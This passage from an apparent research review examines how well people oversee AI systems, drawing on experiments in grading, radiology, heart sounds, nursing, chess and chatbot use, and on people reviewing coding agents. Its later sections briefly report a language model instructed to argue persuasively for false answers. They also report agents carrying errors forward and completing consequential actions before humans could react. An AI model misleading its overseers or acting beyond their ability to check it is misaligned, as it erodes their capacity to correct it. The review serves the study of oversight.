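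*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a much larger version with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, and a list that marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. The 5 was too harsh for some of the exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of teachers that the 5 came from an AI system and told the rest that it came from a colleague. They then asked each teacher what grade the work deserved.

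They measured how far the teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Original grade | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The main analysis measures how large an error remained after teachers had graded, not how many teachers corrected the mistake. Press accounts, however, describe the result as a difference in how many did so. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, for example, says that the AI label on a harsh grade "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction", and the paper's own summary uses similar language.

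The widely quoted figure of 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the teachers. It puts the effect of the label at 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22% of the distance remaining to the fair grade under the colleague label. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair 8, the averages would mean that 46% kept a colleague's harsh grade and 53% kept an AI's. Teachers could give any grade from 0 to 10, so the true shares may be different. But teachers left about half of the error in place even when they believed a colleague had made it, and the AI label clearly added much less than that.

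The label made no significant difference for lenient grades, but the estimate is imprecise, and its interval includes effects as large as the one for harsh grades. However, when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades. Under both labels, teachers corrected less of the mistake when it favoured the student.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence in an AI. The teachers' ratings only partly fit this explanation. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient grades, although the difference was smaller for harsh grades, and they gave these ratings after grading. No group graded the exercise without a suggested grade, so the experiment shows the effect of the label but not how strongly the suggested grade of 5 itself influenced teachers.

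People sometimes defer less to a machine than to another person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms after either a person or an AI had read them. The odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a person. But the AI was wrong more often, so the final decisions were less accurate overall when it read first (80.8%, compared with 85.0% when a person did).

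### Whether expertise protects

Experience may make professionals better at the task itself and more willing to reject bad advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* separates these two effects unusually well. Nine readers looked at brain scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in the blood vessels, with and without an AI's annotations. On scans where the AI marked harmless features as aneurysms, the three experience groups did about equally well without the annotations, rating 60% to 63% of the scans as unremarkable. With the false annotations, that share fell to 23% among inexperienced readers and 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among the very experienced. Since the groups did about equally well alone, the difference must come from how they treated the advice. However, each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

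Other experiments support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 36% of the cases where they saw it before forming their own view, and junior radiologists did so in 42%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that when an AI gave the wrong answer about whether a child was autistic, trainees were never right and fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. The reported percentages imply that these results come from just four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians.

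The main evidence against relying on experience comes from the breast-screening readers, who had a median of 14 years in the job and still found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. The type of error may explain the contrast with the aneurysm readers. An expert can check a false finding by looking at the place the AI marked and seeing that nothing is wrong, but to catch a missed cancer they have to search the whole image as carefully as if they had no AI. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment here compares the two kinds of error across levels of experience.

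Experience can also make people reject good advice. Küper's more experienced dermatologists were slightly less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Having the AI raised accuracy by about one point both for dermatologists with up to five years' experience and for those with more. Among the Greek teachers, the label effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching. It appeared to be larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues urge caution about these differences because the uncertainty ranges of some of these groups overlap, though Monash Business School presents them as one of the study's most striking findings.

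### Distrust without correction

Before they learned which recommendations were wrong, Choudhury and colleagues' participants trusted the wrong ones less than the right ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. These are averages, so they do not prove that anyone knowingly accepted a bad recommendation. Among the dermatologists, trust in the AI explained only about 6% of the differences in how much they relied on it.

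Trust ratings are also weak evidence that people have noticed a system is performing poorly. In the radiography experiment, average trust fell from about 4 out of 5 to about 3.3 after three examinations, although nobody had told participants which diagnoses were right. They may have noticed that the AI was poor, but the experiment had no comparison group with a good AI, and trust might also have fallen there. Choudhury and colleagues gave feedback after every case and used two sets of cases with the same number of errors. More than half of the advice in each set was wrong, but trust declined over one set and stayed level over the other.

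General distrust would not be enough, since it only changes how readily people accept advice. To correct errors without creating new ones, they need to tell which advice is wrong, and their ability to do so depends on how hard the case is.

### Easy cases and hard ones

Some cases are so difficult that overseers would get them wrong even if they ignored the AI, and more vigilance towards the AI would not prevent these errors. The table separates them from the errors that the AI seems to have added. It covers only cases in which the system was wrong or failed to give an alert, and it includes the flight-simulator students for comparison.

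| People and task | Wrong without the AI | Wrong with the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, simulator events with no alert | 3% | 41% | +38 points |
| Screening readers, cancers the AI missed | 29% | 61% | +32 points |
| Radiography students, X-rays | 41% | 51% | +10 points |
| Dermatologists, skin lesions | 49% | 56% | +7 points |
| Qualified radiographers, X-rays | 31% | 36% | +4 points |
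| Screening readers, the AI's false alarms | 79% | 61% | −18 points |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The dermatologists and radiographers saw the advice just after giving their own answers, and committing to an answer may have made them harder to sway. The screening readers, by contrast, had last seen the images six weeks earlier. Still, none of the experiments with a baseline found a loss close to the 60 points that a quick reading of Dratsch and colleagues' figures suggests.

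Almost all the uncorrected errors in the simulator came from people's reliance on the computer, but most of the dermatologists' came from the difficulty of the lesions. If the dermatologists had ignored the wrong advice, they would have been right on 51% of those lesions instead of 44%, so getting them to trust the AI less could raise their accuracy by at most seven percentage points. Further improvement would take better diagnostic skill or evidence that a photograph doesn't contain, such as a biopsy.

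People can also fail to correct errors fully when the task is easy. The Greek teachers only had to count the answers marked correct and award two points for each, yet on average they removed only about half of the error in a harsh grade. Some may have disagreed with the grade the researchers called fair, but the results did not depend on the exact benchmark. Goulas and colleagues kept the task simple to isolate the effect of the label. They leave open whether the ambiguity and time pressure of real grading would make teachers rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

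## Experiments in which the system is worse than its overseer

Experiments that plant a few errors among mostly correct answers test whether people can spot a single bad decision. They don't show what happens when a program deteriorates until the doctor would do better without it, as at the murmur clinic. Schlicker and colleagues recreated that situation with recorded heart sounds.

### A heart-sound program that fails in steps

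Each of the 48 participants used a laptop and headphones to judge 40 recordings from a public dataset. Each trial began with the patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the stethoscope had been. Half of the participants then saw the AI system's answer, "normal" or "abnormal", before they heard the recording, which came with two pictures of the sound. Participants could replay the recording as often as they liked before they gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

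The other half heard the recording, answered and rated their confidence before seeing the system's answer. They could then replay the recording and change their own answers. Their initial answers provide the unaided baseline. After every fifth recording, everyone rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Participants got no feedback during the trials on whether an answer was right.

The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. Without telling them, they had edited its answers by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, again without saying so, as a further sign of a serious malfunction.

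The table shows the system's errors in each block of ten cases, five normal and five abnormal. The last column applies the earlier disagreement formula to a doctor who is right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the system's. The 80% is an assumption for illustration.

| Block | System's accuracy | Normal hearts it called abnormal | Abnormal hearts it called normal | Its "abnormal" answers, out of 10 | Expected disagreements with the doctor, out of 10 |
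|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8.0 |

Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the system. In the other three they did better than the system but worse than the unaided baseline, so whether oversight succeeded in those blocks depends on which comparison is used.

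The system was wrong every time in the last block, so the 58% accuracy there is also the correction rate. Participants who saw the system's answer first scored 65%, and those who had already committed to their own answer scored 52%, close to chance. The second group had scored higher on the same recordings minutes earlier, so they must have changed right answers to wrong ones.

Nobody has a good explanation for why the group that answered first did worse. The 12.5-point gap may be partly chance. A rough calculation from the spread of scores gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 27 points, although the overall pattern of differences between the groups across the four blocks was statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that answering first did not help.

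### What the participants noticed

After the experiment, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. These counts are approximate because the two researchers who sorted the written answers at first agreed only moderately on how to classify them. The experiment also had no comparison group using a system whose reliability stayed constant, and some people in such a group might have reported a decline too.

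Even so, the figures show that case-level and system-level detection can differ widely. In the last block, participants correctly overrode the system's advice on more than half of the recordings, but most did not report that the system had got worse. They may have seen each override as a separate difference of opinion.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. In the group that answered first, confidence in the initial answers fell, although those answers were about as accurate as before. The drop was clear by the third block, but trust in the system was not clearly lower until the fourth. The researchers think the advertised 96% accuracy may have led people to question their own judgement instead of the system's.

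The claim about self-doubt is well supported, since people lost confidence without losing accuracy. The claim about whether confidence or trust fell first is weaker. Over the whole experiment, confidence in final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03, nearly the same amount. Participants rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only twice per block, and their trust ratings varied much more from person to person. A fall of the same size would therefore take longer to show up in the trust ratings. Schlicker and colleagues call this part of their findings exploratory.

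### How much evidence of decline they had

For most of the experiment, the physicians had little information by which to judge the system, so the 12.5% is weak evidence that physicians are bad at noticing a failing one.

The doctor in the table has just been told that the system is 96% accurate. If that were true, the system would be right in six out of seven of their disagreements, so deferring to it would be sensible. In the second block, the doctor disagrees with the system on four or five recordings instead of two or three. Ten recordings are too few to interpret this increase, because a doctor who could judge the system only by disagreements would need about 40 cases to reliably detect a fall in its accuracy from 90% to 60%.

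The disagreements are also ambiguous as evidence of a faulty system. Someone who could not judge heart sounds and guessed every time would disagree with any system, good or bad, on about half of the recordings. A competent doctor would have disagreed with this system about as often in the second and third blocks. A participant who found recorded heart sounds unfamiliar could therefore reasonably have concluded that the system was fine and that they were misjudging the recordings. Only one in six participants had used digital auscultation before, and on average they rated their skill with a stethoscope at 3 out of 5.

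By the end of the last block, the evidence was much stronger. The doctor in the table would disagree with the system on about eight recordings out of ten, and a person who was only guessing would disagree that often about one time in twenty. The pictures no longer matched the sounds either. Most participants now had grounds for suspicion, but most did not report being suspicious. However, they had those grounds for only a few minutes at the end of a session, whereas a clinic with a failing program would see such evidence for weeks.

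Tracking the share of "abnormal" answers would not have revealed the fault, because the system gave that answer for six, seven, six and five recordings in the four blocks while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor systems for shifts in prevalence and across groups of patients. That is good advice for a program that begins to miss murmurs, but it would have failed here because the false alarms and misses cancelled out. Comparing the answers with confirmed diagnoses would have revealed the fault at once.

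### What the design leaves open

Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. But in the group that answered first, unaided accuracy did not change significantly from block to block, so fatigue or harder recordings can't easily explain why the final answers got worse. The mismatched pictures also do not seem to have made the recordings much harder to judge. However, the unaided baseline comes from only 24 people with ten recordings per block, so a modest change could have gone undetected.

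In the last block, the system's accuracy fell to zero and the pictures also stopped matching the sounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes on trust or on what people noticed. It is also unusual for a system to be always wrong, and someone who recognised this could have scored 100% by reversing every answer. Swapped labels might produce such a fault, but most faults would leave a program right at least some of the time.

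The 48 "physicians" were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents (who practise under supervision) and 11 experienced physicians. Taking experience into account did not change the results, but with so few experienced physicians, the experiment could have missed a fairly large advantage from experience.

Participants also had no patient to examine. A doctor at a bedside might catch more errors by noticing breathlessness or swollen legs that contradict a "normal" result, but might also miss more because of being tired, hurried and responsible for several patients at once. The experiment barely tests complacency, because participants had only ten recordings in which to get used to a good system, compared with eight months at the murmur clinic.

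### When people learn the right answers

The heart-sound experiment did not show people the correct answers, so they could not be sure whether they or the system was wrong. In other experiments, researchers showed people the correct answers and changed the system's reliability partway through, and people adapted slowly.

*Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains the records of 100 people who each solved 30 chess problems. For each problem, they picked a move on their own, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. After problem 20, without warning, the share of correct suggestions fell from 80% to 20% for some participants and rose from 20% to 80% for others.

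Liu (2026) reanalysed these records in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. Among the people whose AI got worse, 69.6% of final moves were good in the ten chess problems before the change, 20.8% in the next five, and 32.8% in the last five. The quality of the moves they first picked on their own hardly changed, so the problems had not become harder. The partial recovery suggests that some people had started to discount the AI's suggestions within ten problems.

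Good suggestions had helped produce the 70%, so part of the fall to 21% is only the loss of that help, and Liu overstates the harm by treating the fall as lost human performance. Only 8% of the participants whose recovery Liu could score got back to at least 90% of their earlier level, but this means little because participants may have been unable to reach that level alone. The chess data do clearly show that final moves were about as bad as the AI's suggestions immediately after the change.

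*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) and another paper by the same researchers describe experiments that measured how students revise their estimates of a system's reliability. The students identified ships on a display with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship they learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the adviser's next answer would be right. In one experiment the researchers told students that the adviser had been right 90% of the time, and its accuracy was 90% for the first 40 ships. It fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, depending on which group the student was in, and then returned to 90%.

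The students' estimates moved in the right direction, but they lagged behind the adviser's true accuracy and never fully caught up. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared several mathematical models of this learning on data from 240 students. The basic idea behind the most successful ones is a rule for revising an estimate r after each case:

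new r = old r + α × (A − old r)

Here A is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. A typical α for the slower kind of learning in these data is 0.03. At that rate, if a system's accuracy drops to 60%, a person who believed it was 90% accurate will still estimate its accuracy at about 82% after ten cases and about 69% after 40.

A slow learner is seldom misled by a chance error but takes a long time to notice a real decline. In the model that fitted best overall, each person has both a slow and a fast learner, and switches to the fast one's estimate when the two are far enough apart. The average values for one group of students were learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, with a gap of 0.31 triggering a switch. With these values, if both learners start at 90%, one error lowers the person's stated estimate only to 87%. A second consecutive error lowers it to 38%,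 and one right answer then brings it back to 85%. People who learn this way can therefore react sharply to a short run of errors and then quickly return to nearly their earlier estimate.

The students differed a great deal. In the group whose adviser's reliability fell only to 70%, a model with no learning best described 47% of the students whose estimates clearly favoured one model. The students also had advantages that overseers at work often lack, since they were told the correct answer to every case and asked each time how reliable the adviser was.

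Trust seems to follow reliability even less closely than these estimates do. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received immediate feedback on their performance with an automated aid. Their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust declined in both groups regardless.

### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

A system can also be worse than its overseer on some cases and better on others. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay by researchers who test AI in dangerous workplaces, describes a large experiment on this that they published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Their method, which they call Joint Activity Testing, measures how people perform with an AI separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

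In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with the AI's predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes. The researchers scored them on how well their ratings separated patients heading for an emergency from those who were not.

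Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. On such a scale, a loss of 100% would mean that participants were no more worried about the emergencies than about the other patients, and a larger loss would mean that they were more worried about the other patients. The essay reports that participants did mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Nurses without AI handled these cases easily, so the overseer was a better judge than the system but followed it anyway.

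Highlighting the vital signs did not protect participants. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference, and notes alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. The researchers conclude from further analysis that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the losses did not come from laziness or a deliberate choice to let the AI decide.

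The tool could still do more good than harm, even though the losses look larger than the gains. If every prediction were of either the best or the worst kind, the reported ranges imply that harm would outweigh benefit only if the share of misleading predictions passed a threshold between 31% and 41%. This calculation treats a missed emergency as no worse than a needless worry, so hospitals would set the limit lower. The figures also come from the most extreme of only ten cases, and nearly all participants were students. The researchers are developing software for this kind of testing, so they have an interest in showing that it finds problems.

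Misleading advice sometimes has a weaker effect. Liu also reanalysed an experiment in which 244 people without special expertise made judgements about art. On five cases with wrong advice, their accuracy fell from 51% before the advice to 34% after it. In another experiment, in which 258 people planned trips, accuracy fell only from 47% to 46%. In the art experiment, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42), which suggests that many of them resisted advice whether or not it was right.

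### Pairs in which the person is the better judge

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task and the system, so it helps to pool experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured how well people and the AI did alone and how well they did together. It expressed the resulting 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

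Human-AI pairs did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), a small effect by the usual conventions. Results varied greatly between experiments, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. The second comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because the better score is chosen after the fact and is partly luck.

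The average combines two opposite results. Pairs did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, but when people were better alone, pairs beat both the people and the AI by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this difference with an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same kind of interface and an AI with the same accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
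|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They therefore suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, since most of the experiments did not test how people made that choice.

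The heart-sound experiment appears to contradict the pattern. In the last three blocks, participants outperformed the system, but people working with the system did worse than people working alone. The first block fits the pattern, because the system outperformed the participants and human involvement lowered its accuracy.

Part of the explanation is that the systems' answers were not equally useful. An AI that classifies 73% of bird images correctly can help someone who is right on 81%, provided that they make different mistakes. In the third block of the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, the system reported "abnormal" for three of the five abnormal hearts and three of the five normal ones. Its answers therefore carried no information about which hearts were abnormal, and any influence they had on people could only lower accuracy on average.

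That explains why the pairs did not gain, but people could still have ignored the system and matched their own baseline. They probably didn't because they did not know they were the better judge. The researchers had told them that the system was 96% accurate, nobody told them when that stopped being true, and their own confidence was falling. In an ordinary experiment with a steady system, by contrast, people have the whole session to learn how good it is. An organisation most needs its overseers when a good system fails without warning, and if this explanation is right, the advantage that Vaccaro and colleagues found would disappear in that situation.

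Newer evidence gives further reason not to rely on that advantage. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their work with experiments on generative AI (systems, such as chatbots, that produce text or images). Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. They again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52), although only 171 comparisons included a score for the AI working alone. The shortfall was 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

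In the new data, human-AI pairs beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, beating the person alone means beating the better of the two, so the gain of 0.46 from the earlier analysis has not clearly reappeared with generative AI. That gain may have been specific to the older systems or to the tasks researchers tested them on.

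The two analyses also differ on whether it helps for the AI to explain its answers. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The 2026 analysis also found larger gains in experiments where people and AI did different parts of a task. These comparisons don't prove cause and effect, because experiments that used explanations or divided the work may have differed in other ways.

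AI agents carried out most of the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to copying out the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from another company found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes in its own sample of 30. The analysis excluded experiments with simulated AI, which include most of those in which researchers control exactly when a system fails. Both analyses therefore mainly describe how people work with AI of a given quality, and provide little evidence about systems that deteriorate during use.

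Drift would expose a system to cases unlike those it was trained on. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by another Liu and colleagues, who tested human-AI pairs on such cases in three difficult tasks and found that the pairs did no better than the AI alone. The heart-sound participants did beat their failing system, so people can sometimes improve on the AI's performance in these conditions. To test whether they fell short of their own baseline because they misjudged the system, researchers could repeat the last three blocks and tell half of the participants its true accuracy.

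## Experiments on checking language models and software agents

The heart-sound program gave each answer in a single word, so physicians could only compare it with what they heard. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually gives reasons as well. A reader may notice a false statement or a step that doesn't follow, but reasons can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. These conversations were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. Arguments for true answers persuaded people more than arguments for false ones only when people had been confident in their own answer beforehand.

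A software agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, for instance by editing files or using a web browser, and returns the finished work. The task takes a series of actions, only one of which may be faulty. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of such failures, describes errors that agents carried unnoticed into later steps and consequential actions that they completed before anyone could react. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

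What counts as a wrong decision is also less clear for agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labels agents' work step by step, and notes that a run can contain an error and still succeed if a later step offsets it. An overseer who flags that step has found a real error but not a failed run. A hit rate for agents therefore means little unless the study states whether it measures detection of errors in individual steps or of failed runs.

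### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using problems that quickly bring a wrong answer to mind. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The wrong answer is easy to check, since a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

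Participants solved seven such problems, and most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on about half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

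The 80% overstates how far people deferred, because many of them would have reached the same wrong answer on their own. A group without the chatbot solved 46% of the problems. People with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so its wrong answers lowered their score by about 14 percentage points. That average includes problems on which they never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those, the drop was about 27 points on the problems where people did consult it. Breast-screening readers had a similar drop of 32 points on cancers the AI missed, but the participants here could have checked the answer with simple arithmetic.

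Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give them more wrong answers.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every problem whether they were right. The first two rows of the table cover only problems where participants opened the chat.

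| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers that people rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right AI answers that people rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Problems solved when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Problems solved without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

If rejecting an answer counts as flagging it, the first two rows give a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and d′ rises from about 0.3 to 1.2. People therefore became better at telling wrong answers from right ones, not just more suspicious. But they also became much better at solving problems alone. With the bonus and feedback, they still scored 19 points lower on problems where the AI was wrong than on the problem they solved without it, compared with 12 points lower in the other group. Each person solved only one problem without the AI, so the gap may not really have grown, but there is no sign that it shrank.

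The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the immediate feedback, which overseers at work seldom get.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

An overseer who cannot tell whether an answer is right can still refuse to approve it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still decline to answer when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

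In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, leaving them blank or writing something like "I don't know", while people who could consult it declined 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Access also raised people's confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it. The AI therefore affected more than the questions people couldn't answer themselves. On about 18 questions in every 100, it led people to give a wrong answer, or none, when they would otherwise have been right.

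Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But someone who expects an AI to be good at film trivia has a reason to pass on its answer, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer in these groups. The researchers say it is untested whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much with an AI that is usually right.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this payment rule, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. When the researchers repeated the rule before every question, people asked for the AI's advice 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. Their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and they declined 8% of questions instead of 2%. People without the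 AI declined 41% under the same rule.

These percentages imply that people with the AI lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, while people without it lost about 3 cents. The stakes were small, and larger ones might have made people more careful. Yet the incentive restored only a fraction of people's doubt, even though it should have rewarded them for doubting. Showing the advice automatically, as many search engines now do, gave almost the same result as letting people request it.

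In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people did not learn to distrust a bad assistant through repeated use unless someone told them the right answers. Each person had five conversations with an assistant. Without feedback, an assistant that had always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that had always argued for the right answer persuaded them 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. The researchers had chosen hard questions, which people answered with an average accuracy of 47% in a trial run, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the arguments against.

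### Experts who catch errors but keep their own scores

People with relevant experience do better, though by less than one might hope. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built a system of language-model agents that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives a written reason for each score. Twelve experts, all with a degree and some teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on ten qualities without seeing the system's output. They then saw its scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

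The researchers changed some of the system's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors met their standard for a fair test. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the system's sound scores. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, similar to that of the nurses and physicians who judged a language model's clinical recommendations.

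The experts flagged larger errors more often: 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A four-point error is the largest the scale allows, turning the worst possible score into the best or the reverse. Some misses may reflect differences of opinion about what makes good teaching, because the experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw any AI output. However, the researchers excluded planted errors where the experts had no clear consensus.

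Experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the system's score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude from this that experts often recognised a problem without revising their rating. This need not be a failure, because an expert who has already given a fair score should keep it after seeing a bad one from the system. But an organisation that kept only the final scores could not distinguish an expert who had spotted the error from one who had ignored the system. It would also lose the disagreements that might show the system was getting worse.

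The experts also made errors. When the narrator of a video on cell division placed DNA copying in the wrong phase, all 12 experts accepted the explanation until the system flagged the mistake. Seeing the system's unaltered output reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. That improvement is uncertain because no group scored the videos twice without AI, and the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against reference scores based only on the experts' blind ratings.

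### Where checks of an agent's work break down

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did between receiving an agent's work and approving it, which can help explain why they missed errors in a way that a hit rate alone cannot. The 36 participants, most of whom rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short programming tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote code that participants could read, edit and run on their own examples. They could also question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to make it pass automatic checks, and the instructions explained that these covered only basic functions.

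For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the checks missed. One of the hidden-defect tasks had no usable result, which leaves 71.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, taking account of refunds and cancellations. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, and a reasonable test with a cancelled charge might not either. If someone entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund, the code would show a balance of $50 instead of zero. The person would then have to notice that $50 was wrong, correct the code and test it again.

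| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that failed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent delivers code with a hidden defect | 71 | 6: the person ran only the required checks |
| The person checks further | 65 | 23: the checks were generic, such as rerunning the example |
| The person examines a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5: the risk had nothing to do with the defect |
| The person produces evidence that exposes the defect | 35 | 5: the person did not see what the evidence meant |
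| The person recognises the defect | 30 | 4: the attempted repair failed |
| The person fixes the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, which is why 65 and 40 differ by more than 23. In total they fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%.

More than half of the 43 failures came from people whose checks were too general to expose the defect, and few came from people who did not check at all. In 34 of the 43, the person never produced evidence of the defect. People fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they did produce evidence. The main problem was therefore deciding what to test. In the flight simulators, by contrast, a gauge already displayed the evidence.

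One participant noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same, tested this, and found the defect. Others asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests. That can help if the person understands what the tests cover, but an agent that misread a requirement may misread it again when it checks, in which case its approval adds little evidence.

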